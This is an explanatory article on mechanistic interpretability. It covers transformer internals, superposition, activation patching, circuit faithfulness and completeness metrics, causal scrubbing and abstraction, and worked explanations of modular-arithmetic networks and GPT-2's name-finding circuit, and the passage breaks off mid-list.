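# Fine-grained mechanistic interpretability: how faithful it is, what it leaves untouched, and why it is hard to scale

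## What is a mechanistic explanation of a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts responsible and working out how they act together. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network does its task, which for a language model is predicting text. Developers choose the layout of the function and the training procedure, but nobody chooses the method the trained network uses to perform its task.

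A researcher can print every weight in a neural network and repeat any calculation exactly, but a list of several billion numbers is not an explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares researchers to naturalists studying a complex system whose lowest-level rules they already know in full. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

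### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of similar layers. Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", a transformer splits the text into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often thousands long. Each layer then reads from these lists and adds its output to them. The lists, from their initial values through each layer's update, are called the residual stream.

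Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. At the position of "is", a head computes a short list of numbers called a query. At that position and every earlier one, it also computes two more lists, a key and a value. The head scores each key against the query by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If "France" gets a share of 0.8, most of what the head adds to the stream at "is" comes from the value at "France".

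The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. Its hidden units are the network's neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own input weights, sums the products, and passes the total through a non-linear function. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by this activation, to the stream. For example, a neuron might become active when the stream at "is" carries both "France" and "capital", and its output might favour "Paris".

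If h stands for the residual stream, and one leaves out a rescaling step, a layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each block only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting lists plus everything that earlier blocks have contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this view central because it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions. After the last layer, the model converts the list at "is" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. If the model gets the answer right, "Paris" has the highest probability.

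The weights are the same for every sentence, while the activations change with each one. The "France" neuron above is a guess. A mechanistic explanation would have to identify which heads and neurons in a particular model do this work, if any do, and include experimental evidence for it.

### Features and circuits

Barez and colleagues trace efforts to look inside neural networks back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton studied how networks spread concepts over many units. They follow this work through the image networks of the 2010s, in which researchers found that early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shaped the present programme. The group, then at OpenAI, studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and proposed that single neurons, and even single weights, were worth investigating seriously, much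 as biologists came to study cells once they had microscopes.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" presents three claims as speculative. The first is that networks are built from features that people can understand. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper offers only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, such as curve detectors found in several image networks with different designs.

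A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents. Sometimes a single neuron represents it, but more generally a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If a layer's activations are the coordinates of a point, the feature is more strongly present the farther the point lies in that direction. In an MLP block, the neurons' own axes are special because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such special axes, so there is little reason to expect any single number in it to correspond to a feature.

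A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. For example, one neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Its input weights connect it to features in the previous layers so that windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part excite it. The circuit consists of the *window*, *wheel* and *car* features and the weights between them. Someone who knows this circuit can explain why the neuron responds to a photograph of a van and predict the effect of deleting the wheel connections.

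Some circuits can be understood down to the individual weight. An early curve detector connects to a later one through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, and Olah and colleagues found that the strong positive ones lie along a curve. In effect, the later neuron detects, point by point, whether short pieces of curve line up into a longer one.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues generated images to activate it as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle quality common to all of them. Polysemantic neurons make circuit analysis harder because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each could represent any of 25 connections between meanings.

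The group found a possible reason in the layer after the car detector. There, the car feature seemed to be spread over a number of neurons that mostly detected dogs, and they found no cleaner car neuron. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture. The general superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

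A flat sheet of paper is enough to show how this could work. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small network that squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction assigned to one feature, and b is a list of constants. With three features in two dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so this example spaces them 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The constants in b are zero, and each feature is either off (0) or on (1). To read a feature back, the network multiplies the stored point by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results.

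| Features that are on | Stored point | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is on, the readings for B and C are −0.5, although both are off. This is crosstalk, the noise that features in superposition cause one another. (Elhage and colleagues call it interference.) Here ReLU removes the noise by setting negative numbers to zero, so the recovery is perfect. When A and B are both on, each reduces the other's reading to half its true value. When all three are on, they cancel out, and the network recovers nothing.

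The fan arrangement is more accurate than leaving one feature out only when the features are rare enough. If each feature is on with probability *p*, independently of the others, the fan's average squared error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each, at right angles, and always guess C's average value, which gives an error of *p*(1 − *p*). The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3. When features are on 1% of the time, the fan's error is about 65 times smaller than the alternative's, and when they are on half the time, it is more than twice as large.

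Trained networks behaved in much this way. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were active less often, networks of this kind began to store more features than they had dimensions, at first by placing them in opposite pairs. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Real networks also have far more dimensions than a sheet of paper. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so the crosstalk between any two features can be much smaller than in the fan.

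Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one proposed cause of it. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons to give each feature its own. Even Cammarata, who helped introduce the superposition hypothesis, now disputes it. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and his co-authors misread the car circuit. The hypothesis has nevertheless shaped most of the field's tools, above all the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

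### What makes an explanation fine-grained

Some ways of studying a language model take less effort than tracing its circuits and are good enough for many purposes. But researchers use them to answer different questions, as the sentence about France shows.

A behavioural test would ask the model for the capitals of many countries and count the right answers. If every country on the list is like France, Japan and Egypt, where the capital is also the most famous city, a model that simply names the most famous city will pass, even though it would get Australia wrong. A tester could catch this shortcut by adding countries like Australia, but would have to think of the shortcut first. Barez and colleagues add that such tests can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot establish that it lacks one.

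Saliency maps measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. For the output "Paris", the map would probably highlight "France" and "capital". This is useful for finding mistakes, but it doesn't show what the model did with those words. Some popular versions are also insensitive to the model's parameters.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from activations. If a probe can predict from the activations at "is" which country the sentence mentions, the information is present there, but the model may not use it. Probes can become part of a mechanistic study when researchers then alter the activations along the direction the probe learned and observe whether and how the output changes.

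A model can also write out its reasoning. When prompted to do so, it might write that France is a country in Europe and that its seat of government is in Paris. The network generates this text one token at a time, and the text need not describe what inside the network caused each token.

A mechanistic account would name the heads that carry "France" to the last position, the neurons or features that respond to it there, and what they add to the residual stream. The level of detail is partly a matter of choice. The nodes of a circuit may be whole attention heads and MLP blocks, or single features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the right level depends on what the explanation is for, so someone who wants a guarantee of safety needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge the model's behaviour.

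The same authors offer a definition. A mechanistic explanation, in their terms, is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation concerns the neural network itself, not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks each next token or the tools the model can call. Under this definition, reading a model's written reasoning doesn't qualify, because it counts as an explanation of the whole system.

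An explanation is *ontic* if the parts it mentions really exist in the network, so a fiction that helps people predict the model's behavior would not qualify.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation describes every step from input to output. A correlation, such as the one between temperature and ice cream sales, is not enough. Neither is a purpose, because "the heart is there to pump blood" does not describe how the heart pumps it.

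An explanation is *falsifiable* if an experiment could show it to be wrong. Olah and colleagues had already presented this as an advantage of circuits, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

The definition is stricter than everyday usage. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers use the word "mechanistic" inconsistently. They apply it to any work on the mechanisms by which networks generalise, meaning solve a whole class of problems, including cases absent from their training data.

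### The claims for and against

Advocates of this approach claim two main strengths for it. One is faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches the computation the network performs, as tested by intervening on the network. Correct predictions are not enough to make an explanation faithful. For example, one program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in turn, while another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. A description of one program is a false description of the other, even though their answers always agree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the outputs to match, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate values at each layer to match.

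The other claimed strength is low interference, meaning that the method of study changes little about the network's weights, activations, training or abilities. Some other approaches build a different network that is easier to understand. A concept bottleneck model, for example, has to pass its computation through a list of concepts that people chose in advance, and it often loses accuracy if the list leaves something out. Circuit analysis can start from a network already trained for other reasons. Experimenters may change its activations during a test run, but they can leave the weights unchanged.

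The claimed weakness of mechanistic explanation is that it is hard to scale. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had spent thousands of hours tracing neurons and their connections, often in circuits of fewer than a dozen features, and judged that they had understood only a small part of one vision model. Language models have since grown enormously. Barez and colleagues write that mechanistic analysis requires researchers' time, computing power and slow experiments. They also note that most methods for finding circuits still explain how a model produced one particular token, whereas complex behaviour can unfold over many.

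## How is the faithfulness of an explanation tested?

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Reading the activations with a probe is not enough, because the network may not use the information the probe finds. For example, a neuron's activation could always equal the number of words in the prompt while its output weights are all zero. A probe could read the prompt's length perfectly from this neuron, but deleting the neuron would not change any prediction. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a small network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

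A probe can also learn, during its own training, a task that the network never learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that, without careful experimental design, many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

### Ablation and activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss two prompts that differ in one word: "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Suppose a researcher suspects that the MLP block in a certain layer supplies the city. The researcher first needs a way to measure the behaviour, and a common one is the logit difference. A logit is the score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. Here the logit difference is the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris", so it should be positive for the Colosseum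 and negative for the Louvre. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure more than probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability.

The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and ablates the block, which means removing its contribution. There are three common ways to do this.

Zero ablation sets the block's output to zero. This is simple, but the block may never produce that value. If the block adds roughly the same amount to the residual stream on every prompt, later layers may depend on that amount, and removing it would then disrupt them even if it has nothing to do with landmarks. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, rejected zero ablation partly for this reason and found that it gave noisy results.

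Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts, which removes only the information that varies between them. If the prompts are all about landmarks, the average may still make city names more likely in general, but it will no longer favour Rome when the prompt mentions the Colosseum. However, the average can be a value the component never produces. For example, a number that is always either 1 or −1 may average 0.

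Resample ablation replaces the block's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen prompt. The block does produce such values, but they have no connection with the Colosseum. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for this method. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the input, and resampling removes just that information.

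In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other prompt deliberately:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the block's output.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the block's output with the saved one.
3. Compare the logit difference with its value in a normal run.

Suppose the logit difference is normally 4 for the Colosseum and −4 for the Louvre, and the patched run gives −2. The patch has moved the output from 4 to −2, which is 6 of the 8 points between the two answers, or 75%. Since the prompts are otherwise identical, parts of the network that only handle grammar, or the fact that a place name comes next, have the same activations in both runs, so patching them has no effect. Patching from the Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the language of the text.

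The direction of the patch also matters. Copying the block's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run shows whether its normal output was *necessary* for the answer "Rome", and copying the other way shows whether that output is *sufficient*. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B. If the answer requires both, disrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but disrupting only one has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction, one component at a time, can therefore miss both A and B.

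Some researchers corrupt the prompt with random noise instead of swapping a word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The most important MLP layers stood out two to five times as strongly with noise as with word swaps. They recommend word swaps because noise may push the model into states that no real text produces. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that a drop in performance after ablating one head supports a causal claim only if it exceeds the drop from ablating comparable heads, measured on data not used to choose the head.

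### Scoring a whole circuit

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The usual score is

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the behaviour measured, often the average logit difference over many prompts. M is the whole model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used this formula, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) adopted it for a benchmark that compares methods of finding circuits. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means it matches the whole model on this measure.

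Suppose m(M) = 3.6 and m(C) = 3.1. If the fully ablated model assigns the two answers equal probability, m(∅) = 0 and the score is 3.1 / 3.6, or 86%. But with mean ablation, the average activations may already make the right answer more likely than the wrong one. If m(∅) = 1.0, the score is 2.1 / 2.6, or 81%. This example changes only the baseline, m(∅), but in practice a different kind of ablation would also change m(C), so the score could move further. Two published scores are comparable only if the researchers ablated in the same way and averaged over similar data. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examines this sensitivity.

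The score can also exceed 100%, because some components push against the right answer. A circuit that leaves them out and reaches m(C) = 4.1 scores 114% with a baseline of zero. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers use "faithfulness" for two aims. Someone looking for the parts that help with a task can treat 114% as a good result, but someone trying to explain the model's whole method should count the extra 14 points as an error, since the circuit omits part of that method. The benchmark therefore reports one measure for each aim and calculates both over ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them.

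A circuit's faithfulness score should be read alongside its size, because the whole model always scores 100% and explains nothing. Marks and colleagues wanted a circuit small enough to label by hand for a grammar task in a 70-million-parameter model. Their 86-node circuit scored 21%. Larger circuits in the same study scored much higher, but someone has to work out what each extra node does.

### Completeness and minimality

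A circuit can have a perfect faithfulness score and still leave out half of the model's mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough. Suppose the logit difference is 3.6 when at least one route works and 0 when neither does. A researcher who finds only route 1 and ablates everything else will measure 3.6, so the faithfulness score F is 100%. But removing only route 1 from the whole model also leaves the difference at 3.6, because route 2 still produces the answer.

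A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues test this by removing the same set of components, K, from both the circuit and the model. For every possible K within the circuit, the difference

|m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

should be small. In the example, let K be route 1. The circuit then has nothing left and scores 0, the model still scores 3.6, and the gap of 3.6 exposes the missing route.

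The test is difficult because there are so many sets to try. Wang and colleagues' circuit, which picks the right name to finish a sentence in GPT-2 small, has 26 attention heads, which form about 67 million sets. They removed random sets and some whole groups of similar heads, and the gaps were small. But when they searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one at a time, they found a gap of 3.09, compared with a normal logit difference of 3.56. They also built a simpler circuit without the heads that take over when others fail. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but testing random sets was enough to show that it was incomplete.

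Many later studies use a test that takes less computation, removing the whole circuit once and measuring what the rest of the model can do. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) evaluates circuits this way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula for F to the remainder, so the ideal result is 0. This test catches the missing route in the example above, but it can fail when the routes share a part. If both routes depend on the same early head, and the circuit consists of that head and route 1, removing the circuit also disables route 2. The remainder then scores 0 and the circuit looks complete. Wang and colleagues' test would still find the problem by removing route 1 alone.

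Minimality is the opposite requirement, that a circuit should contain nothing irrelevant. A component with a backup will look useless if it is removed alone, so Wang and colleagues count a component as necessary if removing it makes a clear difference after some other set of components has been removed. In the two-route example, each part of route 1 passes once route 2 is removed. Every head in their circuit passed, although some changed the result by only about 1% of the model's normal logit difference. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), however, found two published circuits whose performance barely changed after they lost 20% of their connections.

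### Causal scrubbing

The scores so far test which components matter, but an explanation must also include what they compute. Two researchers could agree on a circuit, disagree about what every head in it computes, and still get the same F. Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing, which also tests these claims about what the components compute.

The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small diagram of an algorithm and matches each step to a part of the network. In one of Redwood Research's examples, a network receives three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results, while part C and the third number are irrelevant.

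If the hypothesis is right, many activations should be interchangeable. While the network processes (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes every replacement the hypothesis permits, all in the same run, choosing at random among the permitted inputs. It then measures how much of the network's performance remains. A specific hypothesis permits more replacements than a vague one, so it has more ways to fail.

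The group tried this on induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "urs" and copies the token that followed it, "ley". In the standard account, an attention head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it. The induction head's query matches a position marked "urs", its key comes from those marks, and its value is just the token "ley".

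*Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads*, a companion post, studies a small model with two attention layers. The model's average loss was 0.160 on text where induction was likely to help, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on other text. The post reports how much of this 0.053 gap each hypothesis recovered.

| Part of the hypothesis tested | Standard account | Refined account |
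|---|---|---|
| Values only | 90% | 97% |
| Keys only | 79% | 91% |
| Queries only | 51% | 97% |
| All three together | 35% | 86% |

The standard account recovered only 35% of the gap, leaving the loss at about 0.194. Testing only the values would have made this account look nearly right. The refined account let the queries and keys use information from the last three tokens, and it included the effect of first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token. This lowered the loss to about 0.167 but made the explanation more complicated.

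Causal scrubbing depends heavily on the test data. If two properties always occur together in that data, the method can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. Redwood Research lists other ways a wrong hypothesis can pass.

### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should preserve the network's behaviour. Causal abstraction also includes replacements that should change the output, which must then change exactly as the proposed algorithm predicts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of the testing methods it compares and causal scrubbing as the most permissive.

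Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. This hypothesized algorithm outputs 6 for the input (1, 2, 3). The researcher reruns it on that input but replaces the intermediate sum with the one from (4, 5, 6), which is 9, and gets 9 + 3 = 12. Then the researcher does the same to the network, copying the activations at L from its run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3). If L stores x + y and the network uses it as proposed, the network should also output 12.

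One match does not confirm the hypothesis, because the swap would also give 12 (1 + 5 + 6) if L stored y + z. Copying from (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two, since the original hypothesis predicts 12 and the alternative predicts 15. The definition therefore requires the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs, and the same must hold for the location that stores z. Three digits from 0 to 9 already give a million ordered pairs of inputs.

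Exact agreement is rarely realistic for larger networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to approximate matches, which researchers can measure as the share of swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same answer. It also extends the theory to features spread over many neurons, and describes activation patching and causal scrubbing in the same mathematical language.

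One test in the 2021 paper used language networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% right on a hard test set, while one with an older design, the LSTM, got 46%. Geiger and colleagues swapped activations to look for an algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase. They found part of it in the BERT network and none of it in the LSTM. This suggests why the BERT network did better, although the partial match leaves some of its behaviour unexplained.

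### Faithful circuits and faithful reasoning

Researchers also call the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers "faithful" if the written steps are the ones that led to the answer. Asked where the Colosseum is, a model might write that Roman emperors built it, so it must be in Rome, while inside the network the token "Colosseum" leads directly to "Rome". A circuit that describes this direct route could have a faithfulness score close to 100%, even though the written reasoning is unfaithful. Arora and colleagues see this as a reason to trace circuits, since a faithful circuit may reveal steps that the model doesn't write out.

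## Which networks have been explained in full detail?

Researchers have explained only a few networks from input to output, and most of these are small and do one piece of arithmetic. The best known adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 50 and 80, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how the network does this.

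The network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got those pairs right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

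### Addition on a circle

The numbers 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding 80 then means moving 80 places around the circle, and a full turn subtracts 113. The network represents each place by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are its horizontal and vertical coordinates. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency. When k = 1 the numbers are in their usual order, and when k = 14 each number sits 14 places after the one before it.

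For each frequency it uses, the network does the following:

1. The embedding, a table that gives each token its initial list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights compute a score for every possible answer c:

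   cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so the score is 1. With k = 1, however, the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998. The network gets a clearer result by adding the scores from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 18 about −2, while the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 33, would score about 2.6.

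Several measurements fit this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and 433 of the 512 neurons mostly follow a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues then altered the network to test whether it depends on these patterns.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
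| Keep only the cosines and sines of w(a+b) in those formulas | 0.00000006 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five cosines and sines | 5.27 |

The last change makes the network worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of about 4.7. Removing any one of the five frequencies also raises the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency does no harm. The simplified versions do better than the original network, so the explanation seems to leave out mostly noise. That noise is still part of what the network computes, but few explanations of trained networks fit this closely.

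The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues understand grokking. Once they knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how much earlier versions relied on them. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network was still failing on new pairs. Accuracy on new pairs jumped later, as weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

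Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the neurons compute the products of cosines and sines in step 2, the one step left unexplained. They found these products in the neurons' activations, but a neuron only adds up its inputs and applies ReLU.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can add in another way. They named the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Their networks added modulo 59, but a 12-hour clock illustrates the idea.

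The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4, since 16 is the same as 4 on a clock. The midpoint between 7 and 9, another pair with this sum, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All the pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to treat both ends of the line alike. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. The score for c becomes

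|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor depends on how far apart a and b are. It is zero when a and b lie opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre of the circle. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) therefore have the same midpoint but different sums, so a network can't distinguish them using one circle. It can compensate by using several circles of different frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer whose attention always gave every token the same weight. In tests with one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 33% of the answers right with one circle and 91% with three. A transformer with normal attention got 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the distance between a and b. When the group gradually varied the strength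 of attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from one method to the other.

Many of the networks had no clean circles. Among those that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study, so the two algorithms covered a minority of the networks that solved the task.

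Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained the remaining unexplained part of the Pizza networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They found that each neuron responds most strongly to its own direction on the circle, and that the angle in its output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights. Adding up these neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the required score. The result held in another 150 transformers.

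Researchers now dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one general method, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and only the right answer fits every frequency. The Chinese remainder theorem is the exact form of this idea. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. Because 59 and 113 are prime, they can't be split into smaller factors as 15 can, so the networks use an approximate version of the method.

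In a later paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared the inputs to neurons in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, these inputs formed the same disc of midpoints. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

If they are right, Nanda and colleagues' formula for the final scores can still be correct, but part of their account of how the network computes those scores needs revising. The ablations in the table can't settle this because they all change the neurons' activations or the scores, both of which are computed after the attention heads.

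### Multiplication and group operations

Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but for some time their method looked much messier than the one for addition. Analysts expected a few frequencies, as in addition, and found nearly all of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the analysts' choice of coordinates, which made the network look uninterpretable. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remain, and multiplication becomes addition on a circle.

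A harder case concerns groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Two teams studied this kind of network and explained it differently.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, much as the addition network combines rotations. The evidence was that each neuron's weights come from one irreducible representation, a family of matrices for the group that can't be broken down into smaller ones. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) instead reported that most neurons take only a few distinct values. A neuron might have the same value for all reorderings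 that move the first object to second place. Such sets of reorderings are called cosets, and on this account the network narrows down the answer by checking whether it belongs to various cosets.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both observations were correct but that neither explained how the neurons work together. In this account, the matrices permute a small set of vectors, and each neuron uses a pair of vectors from such a set. This also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others of the same size. One common representation needs 25 neurons for a complete circuit, while a less common one needs 100.

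Wu and colleagues then trained 100 networks and used each explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks but nothing for about half, many of which deviated from it. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. They also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right. The results again appeared to support that explanation, so the interventions were weak evidence for it.

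*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in an idealised form of training, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation. For groups in which the order of operations doesn't matter, such as modular addition, the paper also describes how the neurons then combine, through something like a majority vote.

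### Finding the right name in GPT-2 small

Nobody trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, for one neat task. Wang and colleagues picked out one thing it can do, which is to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The 26 attention heads in their circuit fall into seven classes, and most of the work happens in three stages:

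1. **At the second "John",** three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", which marks the name as a repeat. Six other heads produce the same signal by a different route. Two previous token heads record at "went" that the token before it was "John", and four induction heads at the second "John" then attend to "went".
2. **At the final "to",** four S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and collect this signal. (S stands for the subject of the sentence.) Their output changes the queries of later heads so that these attend less to "John".
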